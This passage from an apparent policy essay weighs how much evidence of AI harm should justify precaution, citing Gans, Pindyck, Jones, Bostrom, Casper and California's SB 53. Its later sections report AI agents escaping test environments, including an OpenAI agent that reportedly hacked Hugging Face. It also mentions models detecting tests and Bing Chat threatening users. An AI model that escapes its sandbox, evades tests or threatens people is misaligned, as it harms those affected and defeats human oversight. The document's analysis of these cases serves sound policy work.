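The government accepts a small expected loss to get very useful evidence. If it can't withdraw the technology, two periods of full use are worth −0.10. Its best plan, worth about 0.10, is then to start at about 46% of full use and expand if no harm appears.

Gans compares how much AI use a government should allow in the first period with how much it should allow if it could learn nothing. Here, an optimistic government is one that would allow AI even if it could learn nothing more.

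| How people learn | If they can reverse adoption | If they can't reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Faster | Slower for an optimistic government; often faster for a pessimistic one |
| In the lab or with time | No change | Slower for an optimistic government; no change for a pessimistic one |

So learning through use doesn't always favour speed. Economic Policy, which published the paper, overstates the result in its summary for general readers, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*. The summary states that there is "no reason to delay" when only real-world use can reveal harm. But in Gans's analysis, an optimistic government should still hold back if it can't reverse adoption.

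Environmental economists had much the same argument in the 1980s. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) asks whether people learn about the effects of developing land by developing it or by studying it separately. An oil company has to drill exploratory wells to learn how much oil lies off the California coast, but biologists can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without cutting the forest down. Fisher and Hanemann add that even where learning requires development, a little may be enough, in which case the need to learn is not a reason to develop everything.

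Before a model is released, testers can measure whether it helps with hacking, but they can't easily discover in a laboratory how a chatbot affects lonely people over a year of daily use. For harms that are hard to detect in a laboratory, Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, recommends small experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage, along with ways to make adoption easier to reverse. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose a similar compromise in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, in which a regulator can require a restricted trial of a system and use the results to decide whether to allow its public release.

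### A harm that leaves nobody to learn

Gans's case for faster adoption depends on having a second period. The early loss is worthwhile because the government can use what it learns to do better later. If the harm kills everyone, nobody is left to withdraw the technology. If it kills ten million people, the survivors can learn from it, but withdrawal comes too late for the dead. Suppose that in the two-period example a harmful AI costs 1,000 instead of 2. One period of full use is then worth

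0.65 × 1 − 0.35 × 1,000 = about −349,

and the evidence it provides can still add no more than 0.65 afterwards.

Gans also assumes that damage rises in proportion to use, so a small trial can do only a little harm. That is reasonable for hiring software, where a trial with 1% of employers puts roughly 1% of applicants at risk, but not for a system that might escape human control, because a single copy could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Gans, however, is mostly concerned with lost jobs, misinformation and weak computer security. His historical examples are leaded petrol and the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer. People discovered those harms late, after great damage, but were still able to ban the products.

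Acemoglu and Lensman's model doesn't fit an unsurvivable harm much better. In the model, some industries return to the old technology after a disaster, and economic life continues. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that subtracting damage from output may not be the right way to model existential risk. Their model also counts years without a disaster as reassuring, which makes sense only if the feared disaster could have happened in those years. Ten years without a disaster from today's hiring tools would be good evidence about those tools, but very weak evidence about a superintelligence that nobody had yet built.

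People can learn a lot about catastrophic risks from using weaker AI systems, as long as the lessons apply to stronger ones. But the argument for using a technology to discover its harms fails when those harms could be irreversible and enormous.

### Irreversibility on both sides

*Option value* is the benefit of keeping a choice open until more evidence arrives. In environmental economics, the OECD defines a closely related idea, quasi-option value, as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The fund can't recover money it has spent, so its quasi-option value is the 79 lives from perfect knowledge or the 48 from the test. Fisher and Hanemann warn against confusing quasi-option value, which is never negative, with the overall benefit of waiting, which is negative if the fund loses more through delay than it gains from the information.

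Waiting doesn't always keep options open. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) describes two opposing kinds of irreversibility. A power station's owner who installs equipment to clean its smoke can't get the money back if the smoke turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait. But the damage from pollution can also be permanent, which is a reason to act before the evidence is complete.

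In Pindyck's simplest model, the estimated damage from each unit of pollution moves up and down at random. Uncertainty raises the level of damage at which a government should act by a factor of γ/(γ − 1). If the estimate has no overall trend, γ comes from

½ × (yearly volatility)² × γ(γ − 1) = discount rate.

With a volatility of 20% and a discount rate of 4%, γ(γ − 1) = 2, so γ = 2 and the factor is also 2. The government should therefore wait until the damage is twice as high as an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would require. This is a strong argument for waiting, but it comes from a model in which pollution does its damage gradually and the government can always act next year. A sudden catastrophe could remove the option to act later, so the factor of two does not apply to it.

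Decisions about releasing AI models can similarly be reversed in only one direction. A company that keeps a model's weights private this year can publish them next year, but, as Bengio and colleagues point out, it can't recall weights it has published. Waiting to publish therefore keeps both options open, but waiting to regulate publication may not, because companies could publish in the meantime.

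Documented harms that occur during a delay can be just as irreversible. A city can compensate someone for a wrongful arrest but can't give back five months in jail, and nobody can reverse a suicide. The people harmed during a wait also probably had no part in the decision to wait. Regulators therefore have reason to start with measures they can easily undo, such as the crisis-line rule for chatbots.

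Gan shows that pausing AI development to keep options open helps only under certain conditions. Systems already in use stay dangerous during a pause. If their chance of causing a catastrophe were 1% a month, it would be about 11% over a year's pause. The time gained also has to make later systems safer, and nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe.

Gan illustrates this with a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgements. The final AI system would be about 57 times as dangerous as a proposed monthly limit allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger about 5.8 times. If a laboratory put all its computing power into this research, each halving would take about 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. The laboratory has at most 30 months, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake it. If the research were half as productive,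 it would take about 34 months and the laboratory would run out of time. A government could therefore benefit more from better evidence about how productive safety research is than from another survey of how likely experts think a catastrophe is.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (*Technology Speed Limits*, 2026) favour a less drastic policy than a pause. In their model, evidence about a technology comes both with time and from use. A regulator limits how far a company can scale up the technology in each period and adjusts the limit as evidence arrives. They prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know how the company learns or how much it ignores harm to others. Going slowly now preserves the option of stopping later. They don't settle the hardest practical questions, which are where to set the limit and how to enforce it.

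They also think the 2023 open letter that called for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 looks premature in hindsight. Their reasons are that people have learned a great deal from continued development, which is true, and that more powerful systems have not caused significant harm. People suing OpenAI would dispute the second claim, and even if it is true, it is weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe. If that risk had been 1% a year, the chance of three years without a catastrophe would still have been 97%.

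### Evidence that could arrive in time

The absence of a catastrophe is about the least useful evidence a fund could wait for. Suppose the fund's 5% and 0.01% estimates both cover the next 25 years. Getting through those years without a catastrophe would be 95% likely if the higher estimate is right and 99.99% likely if the lower one is. The fund would therefore reduce its weight on the higher estimate only from 19.8% to 19.0%, and the period of risk it could have acted on would already be over.

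A smaller disaster would be more informative. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of a smaller disaster during the wait is 50% if the chance of catastrophe is 5%, and 10% if the chance of catastrophe is 0.01%. If the fund switched to C only after such a warning, it could expect to save about 132 lives, so waiting would be worthwhile if delay reduced what the programmes can achieve by less than about 24%. This estimate doesn't count the victims of the smaller disaster, and some catastrophes might come without a smaller one first.

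Other evidence doesn't require anyone to be hurt. Capability tests can show within weeks whether a new model has a dangerous skill. Test orders can show whether DNA suppliers catch dangerous requests, and repeated attacks on a safeguard can show whether it is improving. These results are worth waiting for when they are due soon and the fund has already decided which results would change its choice. They are less useful if models can detect when they are being tested.

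Waiting a few years may resolve less of the disagreement about AI risk than people hope, because the most and least worried forecasters largely expect the same events in that time.

Some evidence can't be obtained before a catastrophe. Nobody can observe how an AI system behaves when near-total control is within its reach without giving it the chance to take control. Nobody can learn from experience how well society would recover from an unprecedented attack, or count the catastrophes that a programme has prevented. A government that waits for such evidence before acting has in effect decided not to act in time.

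For many documented harms, by contrast, it is possible to identify a study that would improve the evidence and estimate roughly when it would finish. Researchers could repeat the deepfake experiment on X within a month, and courts may obtain complete chatbot conversations during the current lawsuits. Waiting briefly for such results can be sensible if the fund knows how it will use them and how many people are likely to be harmed in the meantime.

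## What precaution costs

People can die while a government waits for evidence, but acting early can cause deaths too. Reducing one risk may create another, move the risk to other people or remove a benefit. John Graham and Jonathan Wiener's 1995 book *Risk vs. Risk* set out a method for finding these *risk-risk tradeoffs* before choosing a measure. The danger a measure is meant to reduce is its *target risk*, and any danger it increases is a *countervailing risk*.

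Airbags are a simple example. Wiener, in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, cites official American figures from 1997. Driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, or about 79 saved for each one killed. Passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children, or about five saved for each one killed. Weaker passenger airbags would have killed fewer children but saved fewer adults. An airbag that adjusted to whoever was in the seat could do better on both counts, which Wiener calls a "risk-superior" outcome.

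In *What's the Risk in Risk?*, Esty reviews the book and describes its four types of tradeoff. They differ in whether the new risk is the same kind as the old one and whether it falls on the same people. The AI examples here are invented.

| | Same people | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of risk | **Offset:** a pause lets computer chips pile up, and AI then advances in a dangerous leap | **Transfer:** a bank improves its security, and the hackers attack a hospital |
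| Different kind of risk | **Substitution:** a chatbot stops giving medical advice, and a user ignores a symptom it would have recognised | **Transformation:** one country slows AI to avoid a catastrophe, and patients in another wait longer for a drug |

Regulators often miss the risks that regulation itself creates because the people who bear them are scattered or outside the regulator's responsibility. But opponents of regulation can also exaggerate these risks. Wiener thinks regulation has almost certainly done more good than harm overall, and that each claimed tradeoff needs its own evidence. For example, workers who strip asbestos from buildings may get hurt, but the danger of that job should be compared with the danger of the job they would otherwise have had.

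### When the replacement is worse

The same comparison applies to a biased AI tool. If an employer withdraws its hiring software, people will make the decisions instead, and they may be biased too. Suppose 1,000 qualified Black people and 1,000 qualified white people apply for jobs.

| Invented numbers | Black applicants wrongly rejected | White applicants wrongly rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
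| Biased software | 120 | 80 | 40 |
| Human recruiters | 150 | 140 | 10 |
| Corrected software | 85 | 80 | 5 |

Replacing the software with recruiters would cut the racial gap by three-quarters, but 30 more Black applicants would be wrongly rejected. A regulator that looked only at the gap would count this as a success. If the recruiters wrongly rejected only 90 people in each group, withdrawing the software would help Black applicants, so the regulator has to measure the recruiters' errors as well as the gap. Nobody has measured those errors for the New York employer that gave up its hiring software.

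There is better evidence on the health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness. Doctors had a say in who got the extra care but did little to reduce the racial gap, whereas choosing patients by predicted health would have done much more. The doctors had the algorithm's scores, so their choices don't show what they would have done without it. Still, the results favour correcting the software over handing the decision back to doctors.

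Chatbots are a harder case because the people a restriction harms may be impossible to identify. A rule that a chatbot must end any conversation about suicide might protect some users and leave others with nobody to talk to. On the earlier arithmetic, if ChatGPT lowered its users' suicide risk by 1%, shutting those users out would lead to about 720 more deaths a year, and no family would know to sue. If ChatGPT instead raised the risk by 1%, the rule would prevent about 720 deaths a year.

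### What a year's delay has to outweigh

Suppose a government could delay the deployment of advanced AI by a year, and that the delay would cut the chance of the catastrophe by a tenth. With a 1% chance of 10 million deaths, the expected number of lives saved is

0.1 × 1% × 10,000,000 = 10,000.

The delay therefore causes more deaths than it prevents if AI would have saved more than 10,000 people in that year. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives a figure of 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year, so AI would have to prevent only one death in 6,200 to reach that threshold.

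| Chance of the catastrophe | Expected lives saved by the delay | Share of the world's deaths AI must prevent to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 in 620,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 6,200 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 1 in 1,240 |

These thresholds are low for a technology that might transform medicine. Suppose a year's delay led to 1.2 million deaths, as in the earlier example of a halt. Even if a catastrophe that would kill 10 million people were otherwise certain, reducing its probability by a tenth would save only a million lives on average, so no probability of such a catastrophe could justify the delay.

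The result changes if the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. The same delay would then save 8 million expected lives at a 1% chance of catastrophe, and it would outweigh 1.2 million deaths at any chance above 0.15%. Someone who argues for a delay therefore has to say which disaster it is meant to prevent. The one-tenth reduction in the chance of catastrophe is also an assumption. A delay that nobody used for safety work might reduce the chance by much less, though it could still be useful for learning.

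### Economic growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) calculates the highest risk of extinction that would be worth taking for faster growth. In the main version of the model, society either never uses advanced AI, and average consumption grows by 2% a year, or uses it, faces a single, immediate risk that everyone dies, and gets 10% annual growth if they survive.

The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, which economists represent with a number, γ (gamma). When γ is 1, the value of consumption is logarithmic, so doubling it is worth the same to a rich person as to a poor one. When γ is higher, extra consumption matters less to people who already have a lot, and they are more averse to gambling with what they have.

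| Highest acceptable risk of extinction | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ just above 1 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

In a 2025 talk, Jones described the limits for the two higher values of γ as "2% or less", but that is correct only for γ = 3.

The limit falls so steeply because wealth can improve a life only so much when γ is above 1. At γ = 2, Jones's formula gives a year of life at today's American consumption a value of 6, and a year with infinite consumption a value of 7. If consumption would otherwise stay constant, people should accept at most a 1/7 chance, about 14%, of losing their future, even for limitless wealth. Since they would get steadily richer without AI, the limit halves to 7.1%. Under logarithmic utility, the value of a year of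 life has no ceiling, so enough wealth can compensate for almost any risk.

Better health has no such ceiling either. A lower death rate gives people more years of life, and extinction takes years of life away, so the two trade off directly. Jones reduces the value of future years by 2% a year, half of it for ordinary mortality and half for a preference for the nearer future. Halving mortality lowers that rate to 1.5%, which makes the expected future a third more valuable. A person could then accept a risk of up to

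1 − 1.5%/2% = 25%

for the health gain alone, and the extra consumption adds a little more.

The choice of γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, can matter as much as the forecast of extinction risk. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. In Jones's model, that risk is worth taking for growth alone if γ is 2, but not if γ is 3. If AI also halves mortality, the risk is worth taking in both cases.

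Giving more weight to the distant future makes the results more extreme. If AI makes consumption infinite but doesn't improve health, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, because extinction would destroy a future that carries almost all the weight. If AI also improves health, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because AI lowers the discount rate from 0.55% to 0.05%, and 1 − 0.05/0.55 is 91%. This result depends so much on a rate near zero that it is a poor guide to policy.

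Jones also notes two important omissions. The model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, and many people would disagree. It also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added that option, and results after a 2025 correction to the code showed that pausing was best in some cases. So even if a risk is acceptable compared with never using AI, it may be too high if waiting is possible.

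### Waiting for a cure

Bostrom does consider waiting, and counts only the interests of people alive today. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. People now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they might have 1,400. Launching it at once would then raise average life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below

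1 − 40/1,400 = 97%.

If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. The average can be misleading, though. At a risk of 96%, everybody would very probably die young, and the average is high only because people would live so long if they survived. When Bostrom allows for people's aversion to such gambles and for safety research that reduces the risk over time, the best plan is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it fully. He expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers have the finished system to study.

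His assumptions can also test the one-year delay that cuts the risk by a tenth. An average of 40 remaining years corresponds, in his model, to a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. If p is the risk of extinction, waiting is better when

0.975 × (1 − 0.9p) > 1 − p,

which requires p to be above about 20%. But 62 million deaths among 8 billion people is a death rate of under 0.8%, because much of the world's population is young. With the actual rate, waiting is better when p is above about 7%. The simplification therefore makes a short delay look about three times as costly as it would be.

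Häggström, a 58-year-old mathematician, fears that AI will kill him before he is 65, and he finds this kind of accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. Someone who thought the risk was that high could accept Bostrom's formula and still want to wait, if waiting made AI safer.

### How good is the evidence for the benefits?

The claim that delaying AI would lead to deaths needs the same scrutiny as the claim that AI might cause them. Some of AI's medical benefits are well measured. The Swedish MASAI trial (The Lancet Digital Health, 2025) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening or to screening in which AI helped radiologists read the images. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% fewer readings to do. This is much firmer evidence than any forecast, but finding more cancers does not necessarily save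 lives, and some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm.

The trial would be a good argument against banning all medical AI. But it provides little evidence about what we would lose by delaying superintelligence, because hospitals could keep using the screening software during the delay. The same is true of most benefits measured so far, since they come from existing systems.

The benefits of more powerful AI can only be forecast. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, expects AI to produce more drug candidates, with larger effects and fewer side effects, including some for currently untreatable diseases. He admits that nobody knows exactly how this will happen, and as Anthropic's chief executive he has a commercial interest in optimism. His forecast has no better reference class than a forecast of catastrophe has. Past drugs show that new medicines can save many lives, but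 not how many more medicines a superintelligence would discover or how soon.

Amodei also points out that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European regulation, so delaying AI by a year would cause few deaths that year for lack of new drugs. But it would also push back the benefits of every later year, so the total loss is roughly the number of lives AI would save in a year once its drugs were in wide use. The loss would be smaller if regulators became so overloaded that new candidates had to queue, because some of the drugs would have been waiting anyway. Faster approval could also make up for the delay. If better methods of testing safely took two years off the process, then even with a one-year pause in AI, patients could get a drug a year sooner than they would with neither change.

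Jones adds that large benefits and large risks probably go together, since an AI capable of transforming the economy is also the kind most likely to endanger humanity. It is therefore inconsistent to count the cures from a superintelligence while estimating the risk as if AI will stay much as it is, or to assume a superintelligence when estimating the danger but today's chatbots when estimating the benefits lost to a pause. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor that to benefit from AI's abundance "you need to avoid the risks involved". Extinction would rule out those benefits, but that doesn't settle how much benefit people should give up for a small reduction in risk.

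Gan estimates the cost of precaution in lost services instead of lost lives. In one scenario, a laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research and then develops AI at the usual speed. The chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose all the value they would have received over the first two years, and 13% over five years. If safety research is more productive, a 7.5-month pause meets the same safety limit, and the five-year loss falls to 4.1%. These figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements, so they are a more reliable guide to how the loss would vary than to how large it would be.

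### Rivals abroad and power at home

A common objection to restrictions is that AI development will simply move elsewhere. In the delay example, the effect on expected lives is

10,000 × (1 − share of the danger removed that reappears elsewhere × how much worse it is there).

If 30% of the delayed work reappears in a country where it is twice as dangerous, the delay saves 4,000 lives instead of 10,000. If half of it does, the delay saves no lives, and if more than half does, the delay causes more deaths than it prevents.

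AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* replies that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have less advanced models to imitate and fewer new methods to steal. The project's own estimates, which Gan reports, fit this argument. They put the leading country four to eight months ahead, but suggest that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped, which means the rival would advance at only a third to two-thirds of the leader's former pace. These estimates are judgements too, and they support a delay of about a year, not an indefinite one.

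A treaty could reduce the problem by restricting both countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a long halt because perhaps five years might not be enough. It acknowledges that this would give up useful AI and the American lead, and that verification could expose sensitive information. Bostrom warns that some countries might cheat in secret, or that accusations of cheating might cause a conflict.

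The other common objection is that restrictions concentrate power. A government that can block an AI model can use that power against a company it dislikes, and an exemption for national security could move the most advanced work into the military, where outsiders can see less of it. Restrictions on openly released models would fall hardest on the people and small firms that rely on those models, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their essay for AI as Normal Technology.

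How serious this is depends on the design of the rule. The AI Futures Project thinks a legal limit on each company's monthly risk would work best in principle, but admits that a malicious government could abuse it more easily, because assessing the risk takes judgement. Requiring every leading company to devote the same share of its computing power to customers and safety research leaves less room for favouritism. Amodei wants governments to be able to block models only for four specified dangers, with protections against political or arbitrary decisions, though these would still depend on courts and officials willing to enforce them.

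Leaving AI unrestricted could also concentrate power. Amodei warns that a government could use powerful AI to watch its citizens or to command weapons that never refuse an unlawful order. A fair comparison has to include both that danger and the danger of giving a government the power to license models, and there is no reliable estimate of how likely either one is.

Acting too early or too late can make later policy worse. Bostrom worries that a premature pause will seem pointless and make people less willing to pause when it matters. IFP, an American think tank, worries in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* that if a government prepares too little, it will face a backlash once AI causes disruption and rush into badly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centres. Preparing now to measure what AI systems can do, without yet restricting them, would reduce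 both dangers at a fairly low cost.

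## How much proof each kind of action needs

It would be strange to demand as much evidence for measuring what AI systems can do as for a long halt to their development. Measurement wastes little even if the systems turn out to be safe, but a long halt could lead to many deaths.

Courts vary their standard of proof for this reason. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. In an ordinary dispute over money, mistakes in either direction are about equally bad, so a court has to be only more than 50% sure.

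### The threshold

Let p be the probability that a danger is real, C the cost of acting against it, and L the loss that acting would prevent if the danger is real. Acting costs C either way. Doing nothing costs L if the danger is real and nothing if it isn't, which is p × L on average. Acting is therefore better when

p × L > C, or p > C/L.

Take the catastrophe that would kill 10 million people, and value each life at $10 million, as US agencies do. Suppose a rule that makes AI companies report incidents costs $10 million and removes one part in ten thousand of the danger. If the catastrophe would otherwise happen, the rule saves 1,000 lives on average, worth $10 billion. The threshold is

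$10 million / $10 billion = 0.1%.

Now suppose a ban on publishing the weights of capable models costs $500 billion in lost uses and removes one part in a hundred of the danger. It would save 100,000 lives, worth $1 trillion, so the threshold is

$500 billion / $1 trillion = 50%.

None of the fund's advisers puts the chance of catastrophe above 5%, so they can all reject this ban without settling their disagreement. The reporting rule is worthwhile at their best estimate of 1%, but not at their lowest estimate of 0.01%.

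But a costly measure doesn't always need strong evidence of danger. If the ban removed a third of the danger instead of a hundredth, its threshold would fall to 1.5%. Its supporters would then mainly need evidence that the ban worked that well.

The formula assumes that the government cares only about expected value. A government that follows a precautionary principle might act at a lower probability, while one that fears abuse of its own powers might include that danger in C and wait for a higher probability.

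### The dispute over "evidence-based" policy

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that a risk should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies against it. They also wanted more research on *marginal risk*, the danger AI adds to what people can already do without it. Their position fits the formula reasonably well, because the evidence they ask for rises with the commitment. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants regulators to understand the marginal risks before they depart from existing rules at all. His position is much harder to defend, because it would delay a $10 million reporting rule as well as a $500 billion ban.

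In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply that the available evidence is skewed, partly because companies choose what to disclose. For example, in February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the decisions that led to it.

Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily train a language model not to make hostile statements about a group, but models trained this way still express subtler biases in how they describe people. A good record can mislead, too. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before the 1986 disaster, and those successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings.

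A small calculation shows how much disclosure matters. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous flaw, and that its maker would publish evidence of the flaw only one time in five. If no evidence appears, the probability of a flaw falls only to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) = 44%.

If a law revealed such evidence nine times in ten, seeing none would reduce the probability to 9%. People who want to show that AI is safe therefore also have good reason to support disclosure rules.

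Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil fuel interests used calls for more research to delay regulation, and that five of the 17 people who wrote the Bommasani article had industry ties that it did not list. Those ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but they don't refute it. Casper and colleagues also warn against treating everyone who asks for more evidence as a single group.

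Skewed evidence can also hide present harms, such as subtle bias, or make catastrophic risk look greater than it is. Timnit Gebru, for example, complains that the leaders of AI companies exaggerate how powerful their systems are. Allowing for the skew could therefore raise some estimates and lower others.

### Rules on process and rules on substance

Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from *process* regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because governments can use them to make companies produce information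 that would help people understand the risks.

They list 15 goals of this kind, including registering the most advanced models, assessing their risks, documenting how to shut them down, protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents. By their count, the United States had fully achieved only one as of February 2025, a government institute for studying AI.

The formula supports their argument if it includes the value of the information a rule produces, V. The threshold then becomes

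(C − V)/L.

If the reports from the $10 million rule were expected to provide $4 million in value by improving later decisions, the threshold would fall from 0.1% to 0.06%. If they were worth more than $10 million, the rule would pay for itself even without counting any lives it might save directly. Someone already certain that AI is safe would put V near zero, but few people can justify that much certainty.

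The distinction is less useful for estimating cost. Suppose a law requires an outside assessment before each release. The assessor charges $2 million and takes four weeks, and the model would have been worth $100 million a week to its users. This process rule costs $402 million per release, more than many narrow bans would. If officials can also reject assessments at their discretion, the rule is effectively a licensing requirement.

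Casper and colleagues answer that process rules are usually much less burdensome than substantive ones, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to carry out risk assessments. That is a good defence of rules that only require documents, but a weaker defence of a rule that delays a release. A government should therefore estimate the burden of each rule instead of assuming it is light because it is called a process rule.

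Process rules can also fail to produce evidence. New York City's audit law for hiring software has produced few public audits. Such a rule has a low C, but its V may be close to zero.

Another objection is that reporting rules are the first step towards heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the reports persuaded policymakers that more regulation was justified. Supporters of evidence-based policy can hardly object to that. Despite their rhetoric, the two sides agree on some measures. Bommasani's group also called for incident reporting and monitoring, although Casper and colleagues complain that it gave regulators no particular role in either.

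### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the most advanced AI models. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California urged Governor Gavin Newsom to reject it, writing that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or harmful weapons from such models. Newsom vetoed the bill and said that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

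Lofgren was right that no advanced model had caused mass casualties, but that was weak evidence that the danger was small. Such evidence could justify a veto only if the bill's drawbacks were large enough relative to its benefits. Lofgren's group made part of that case by warning of unintended consequences for American competitiveness. They accepted that the risks might justify the precaution, but thought the evidence at the time suggested otherwise. To apply the formula, they would also have needed to estimate how much danger the bill would remove.

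Newsom convened a group of experts, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who had written SB 1047, used its recommendations to expand a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, a summary in a database of AI laws, large developers must assess catastrophic risks and publish a safety framework and transparency reports. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* adds that developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if harm is imminent. The law also protects whistleblowers, and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties.

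Nearly all of this is process regulation. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and officials check what they say. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as an attempt to ease the evidence dilemma by generating evidence for later policies. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) is less approving and reports that technology industry lobbying weakened the California bill.

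SB 53's first big test came in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed the earlier bill.

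A near miss like this is among the most useful evidence a government can get about catastrophic risk, because it shows a safeguard failing before anyone dies. The public learned of it because OpenAI announced it. A less candid company might have kept quiet, so a law meant to generate evidence should set a reporting threshold low enough to cover such cases. A lower threshold would bring in more trivial reports, but reading those takes fairly little work.

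California has since moved towards stronger measures. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety rules. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the hack, alleging that its practices are a public nuisance and its safety promises are deceptive. OpenAI said the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

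Two days later, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommended mandatory safety standards, continuing independent oversight, and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. These recommendations are not law. They would also let the state cap AI systems' development of their own successors, which would be a substantive rule.

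SB 53 remains in force, and the state must begin publishing annual summaries of reported incidents by January 2027. Congress might override the law before then. A House draft from June would block state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state laws but would let the federal government stop the release of unsafe models.

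Newsom's change of position could support either side of the dispute. He asked for empirical evidence in 2024, and his office now cites dozens of incidents in which models escaped their test environments. That is how evidence-based policy should work, but the evidence came from failures that happened to be survivable, and California went two years without the protections it now wants.

### The same demand about discrimination

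Some people also call for more evidence of harms that are already documented. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford University centre, who said there had not been "massive evidence" of AI discrimination and called action on it "a solution in search of a problem".

The evidence on discrimination is uneven, but it includes the health-care algorithm whose manufacturer confirmed it was biased. A shortage of complaints is little reassurance when few victims can detect the harm.

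The threshold formula also applies here. Suppose checking one hospital's algorithm costs $200,000, and finding a bias would let the hospital provide $4 million worth of better care. The check is worthwhile if the chance of finding a bias is above 5%. Banning the algorithm would require much more evidence, including evidence that the doctors who replaced it would be fairer. Anyone who supports reporting rules for catastrophic risks because the evidence is thin should support them for hiring and medical software for the same reason.

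### Measures that help at any level of risk

Bommasani has since helped look for policies that don't depend on settling how large the risk is. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) favour a broad set of defences and argue that society's resilience "must become central". They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want protections that work even if some models are dangerous.

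If better security for hospitals costs $100 million and prevents $120 million in losses from ordinary criminals, it is justified without any evidence about catastrophe. But a measure that helps at every level of risk isn't necessarily the best at every level. Suppose the fund could also spend its $100 million on a resilience programme that saves 90 lives from ordinary attacks and cuts the chance of catastrophe by one part in 5,000.

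| Chance of the catastrophe | Programme A | Resilience programme | Programme C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 lives | 90 lives | 1 life |
| 1% | 100 lives | 110 lives | 100 lives |
| 5% | 100 lives | 190 lives | 500 lives |

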